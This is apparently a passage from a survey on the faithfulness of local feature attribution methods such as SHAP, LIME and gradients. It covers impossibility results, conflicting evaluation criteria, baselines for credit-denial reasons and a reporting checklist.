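In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved, as their main result, that a user who relies on a complete and linear attribution method to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x may do no better than random guessing. A method is complete if its shares add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear if its shares for a sum of models are the sums of the shares for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The result also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as most families of neural networks.

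Suppose two models each take a single feature, and both output 0 at a baseline of −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.5. Near x, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. Completeness requires the feature's share to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 for both models. Any rule that infers from this share whether the output is rising or falling will therefore be wrong about one of them.

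The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or LIME with its usual weights, because neither is complete. It also does not cover a model that the user knows to be linear. SHAP's values are still correct as an account of the difference from the baseline, since both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. For questions about behaviour near x, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model repeatedly, which is more direct. In the example, the outputs at 0.45 and 0.55 would be enough to answer the question.

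Sarpong and Commey cite this work as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. Their claim is stronger than the result above, which concerns what a single complete and linear method leaves undetermined. The step function supports their conclusion more directly, because the gradient and SHAP differ there even though both are exact.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers whether an explanation adds to what the user already knows about the model, which is that it belongs to some class of functions. If the class is very broad, common explanations are uninformative. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

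For example, if the model could be any function, the user can't infer anything about its output at x = 0 from a gradient of 0 at x = 0.5. If the user knows that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit, the outputs at those two points can differ by at most 2 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.25. The paper conjectures that a model has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. If that is right, local explanations are least useful for complicated models, which are the ones people most want explained.

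### Explanations that do not state where they apply

A linear explanation is hard to check if nobody knows which inputs it is about. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for explanations of classifiers:

- Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same predicted class.
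- Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same predicted class, even if its own explanation is different.

If a list of coefficients comes without a region, nobody can check whether it applies to a given input, the way they could with a rule such as "z is above zero". Dasgupta and colleagues therefore analyse only the consistency of LIME, SHAP and gradients, not their sufficiency.

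The missing region matters in the step example. Suppose the data run evenly from −1.5 to 2.5, and the explanation of x = 0.5 is "the output is 1 and the slope is 0". The explanation's sufficiency is 62.5% if it applies to all the data and 100% if it applies only above zero, even though its numbers are the same in both cases.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. SHAP's shares plus a constant add up to the model's output, so two inputs with the same shares must have the same output. LIME lacks this guarantee. With the data above, the inputs −0.3 and 0.3 fall in the same bin and get the same default LIME explanation, although the model puts them in different classes.

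However, perfect consistency is weak evidence that an explanation method is faithful. An "explanation" that just repeated the model's output would be perfectly consistent, and so would SHAP values assigned to the wrong features. With continuous features, two inputs rarely have exactly the same explanation, so there is little to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify these properties of a black-box explanation method from samples unless some inputs share an explanation.

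Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include the region in their definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution faithful only relative to a set of changes and a tolerance. It must predict the effect of every change in the set to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. By the first condition, a slope of 0 at x = 0.5 is right for any change smaller than 0.5, but wrong for a decrease of 0.6. The second condition would exclude many common baselines, such as grey patches or averages that describe impossible people. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which designed its own language model to meet the definition, partly by training it on text with missing words. A model trained in the usual way may not meet it for any convenient set of changes.

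### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Faithfulness scores can conflict in the same way as explanations. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity can also rank the same two explanations differently depending on how the input is changed. In the step example, a slope of 0 scores better than a slope of 1 when the changes to z are small and random, but a slope of 1 scores better when the change always moves z from 0.5 to −0.5.

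To prove that three common criteria conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, each on or off. The output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off only feature 1 lowers it by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The table shows scores for three explanations. Infidelity is measured by switching off one feature at a time, preservation by keeping only the top two features on, and deletion by switching those two off.

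| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Preservation (lower is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. Feature 1 has by far the largest effect when the other three are on, but features 1 and 2 have almost no effect by themselves. The model is fairly ordinary in that switching on a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that reversals can happen but does not establish how often.

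#### Three parts of a criterion

Shanklin and colleagues describe a criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They express eight published criteria in this form, including these five:

| Criterion | Altered inputs | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x with random changes | The explanation predicts the change in output | Average |
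| Faithfulness correlation | x with random sets of features at their baselines | The output falls more when the set's importances add up to more | Correlation |
| Deletion | x without its top features | The output falls | Average |
| PGI | x with noise on its top features | The output moves in either direction | Average |
| PGU | x with noise on its other features | The output stays the same | Average |

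ROAR does not fit, because it trains a new model instead of querying the original one.

Shanklin and colleagues use this description to argue that the conflict arises because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness but fill in its details differently, not because they disagree about what faithfulness is or measure the same thing with different errors. All eight criteria check an explanation's claim against the model's outputs. But the explanation is a list of numbers, which doesn't determine what claim to check, so each criterion has to specify one.

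This diagnosis fits the step function well. But the criteria have common ground partly because the description admits only those that compare the outputs of a fixed model. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would disagree about the idea itself, not just its details.

### Reasons for refusing credit

If the general idea of faithfulness leaves details open, the setting may fill them in. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure has four steps:

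1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and this baseline among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

For notices of a fixed length, this ranking is equivalent to a version of faithfulness correlation, which reveals the ranking's implicit choices, including the baseline. Suppose applicants need 50 points to pass a scorecard, and one applicant has 20 for income and 10 for credit history. Applicants who only just pass average 25 points for each. Compared with them, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 15 short on history, so history is the main reason for refusal. Compared with a very strong applicant who has 45 points for income and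 30 for history, the shortfalls are 25 and 20, so income becomes the main reason.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a baseline close to the pass mark suits this setting, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it and should help the applicant qualify. The official interpretation of the rule lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The procedure allows such a baseline, but Nair and colleagues' own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

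The legal support for using the pass mark as the baseline is weaker than the practical argument. The purpose of the notice may favour the pass mark, but the same official interpretation also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants and does not require any particular method.

The setting helps even less when features interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice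 would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear to have an effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that there are competing considerations and that the setting does not settle the choice.

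### Does conflict make the metrics unreliable?

A more pessimistic view is that criteria that contradict each other should not be trusted. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who found that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who argue that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal for networks that process graphs.

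The step function is a good reason to doubt that this view holds in general. One criterion can favour a slope of 0 and another a slope of 1 even though both measure exactly what they should, and making either more precise would not make them agree. Disagreement between criteria is evidence against them only if they are supposed to measure the same quantity.

Other findings do count against particular metrics, whatever the context or the user's purpose. Examples are PGI's failures on deceptive models and the reversed fidelity score in the malnutrition audit. Sarpong and Commey also cite 2020 work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that some metrics for image explanations depend strongly on settings that the original authors had not documented.

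In practice, context may also leave several criteria to choose from. Even in lending, which has a statute, an official interpretation and decades of practice, context only narrows the choice. Most uses of LIME and SHAP offer much less guidance, so a developer could try several criteria, keep one on which a favoured method scores well and justify it afterwards. Choosing and justifying the criterion before computing any scores would make this harder.

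Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for when two explanation methods disagree. The tester first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and their treatment of absent features, and then measures the sampling error of each. The tester should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods pass all three checks. In the step example, the gradient and SHAP would fail the second check because the gradient has no baseline.

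### What a report should state

The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey ends with a checklist of ten items for any study that uses local additive explanations:

1. The model, its training data and the exact output under explanation, such as a probability or its log-odds.
2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping, rescaling or removal of signs before display.
3. The baseline or background data.
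4. How the method treats absent features, or how it samples the neighbourhood.
5. The path or sampling design, including the number of samples.
6. Which mathematical properties the method has, such as completeness, and which it lacks.
7. The approximation error, random seeds and variation between runs.
8. A sanity check, which repeats the explanation after randomising the model's parameters or the training labels. The explanation should change.
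9. At least one score for faithfulness and one for stability.
10. The known failure modes that could apply.

Some disputed results, such as SHAP's low scores on the 40-dataset test, would be easier to interpret with this information.

The checklist is weaker on evaluation, because it requires a faithfulness score but not a reason for choosing that score. The worked example describes a tree ensemble that predicts loan defaults from 14 features, with exact SHAP values and 1,000 background rows. Its faithfulness score is an infidelity of 0.012 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Infidelity is a poor test of SHAP values, as the running example showed, and a tree ensemble's output often stays the same under such small noise. Where it does, an explanation of all zeros has an infidelity of 0 and scores better than the exact SHAP values.

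The three-part description from Shanklin and colleagues would fill this gap. A report would also name the altered inputs, the result that counts as good and how results are combined, and explain why these choices suit the intended use. It would also help to state the region where the explanation should hold and the score of an uninformative explanation on the same test.

Such a report can be brief. For the step function, it might state that 0.48 is the slope of the least-squares line fitted on normally distributed inputs with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and that it describes the model's trend over that range. On new inputs from the same distribution, the line's mean squared error is 0.075, compared with 0.133 for the best constant. A reader with this information would not think that a gradient of 0 or a SHAP value of 1 contradicts the slope.
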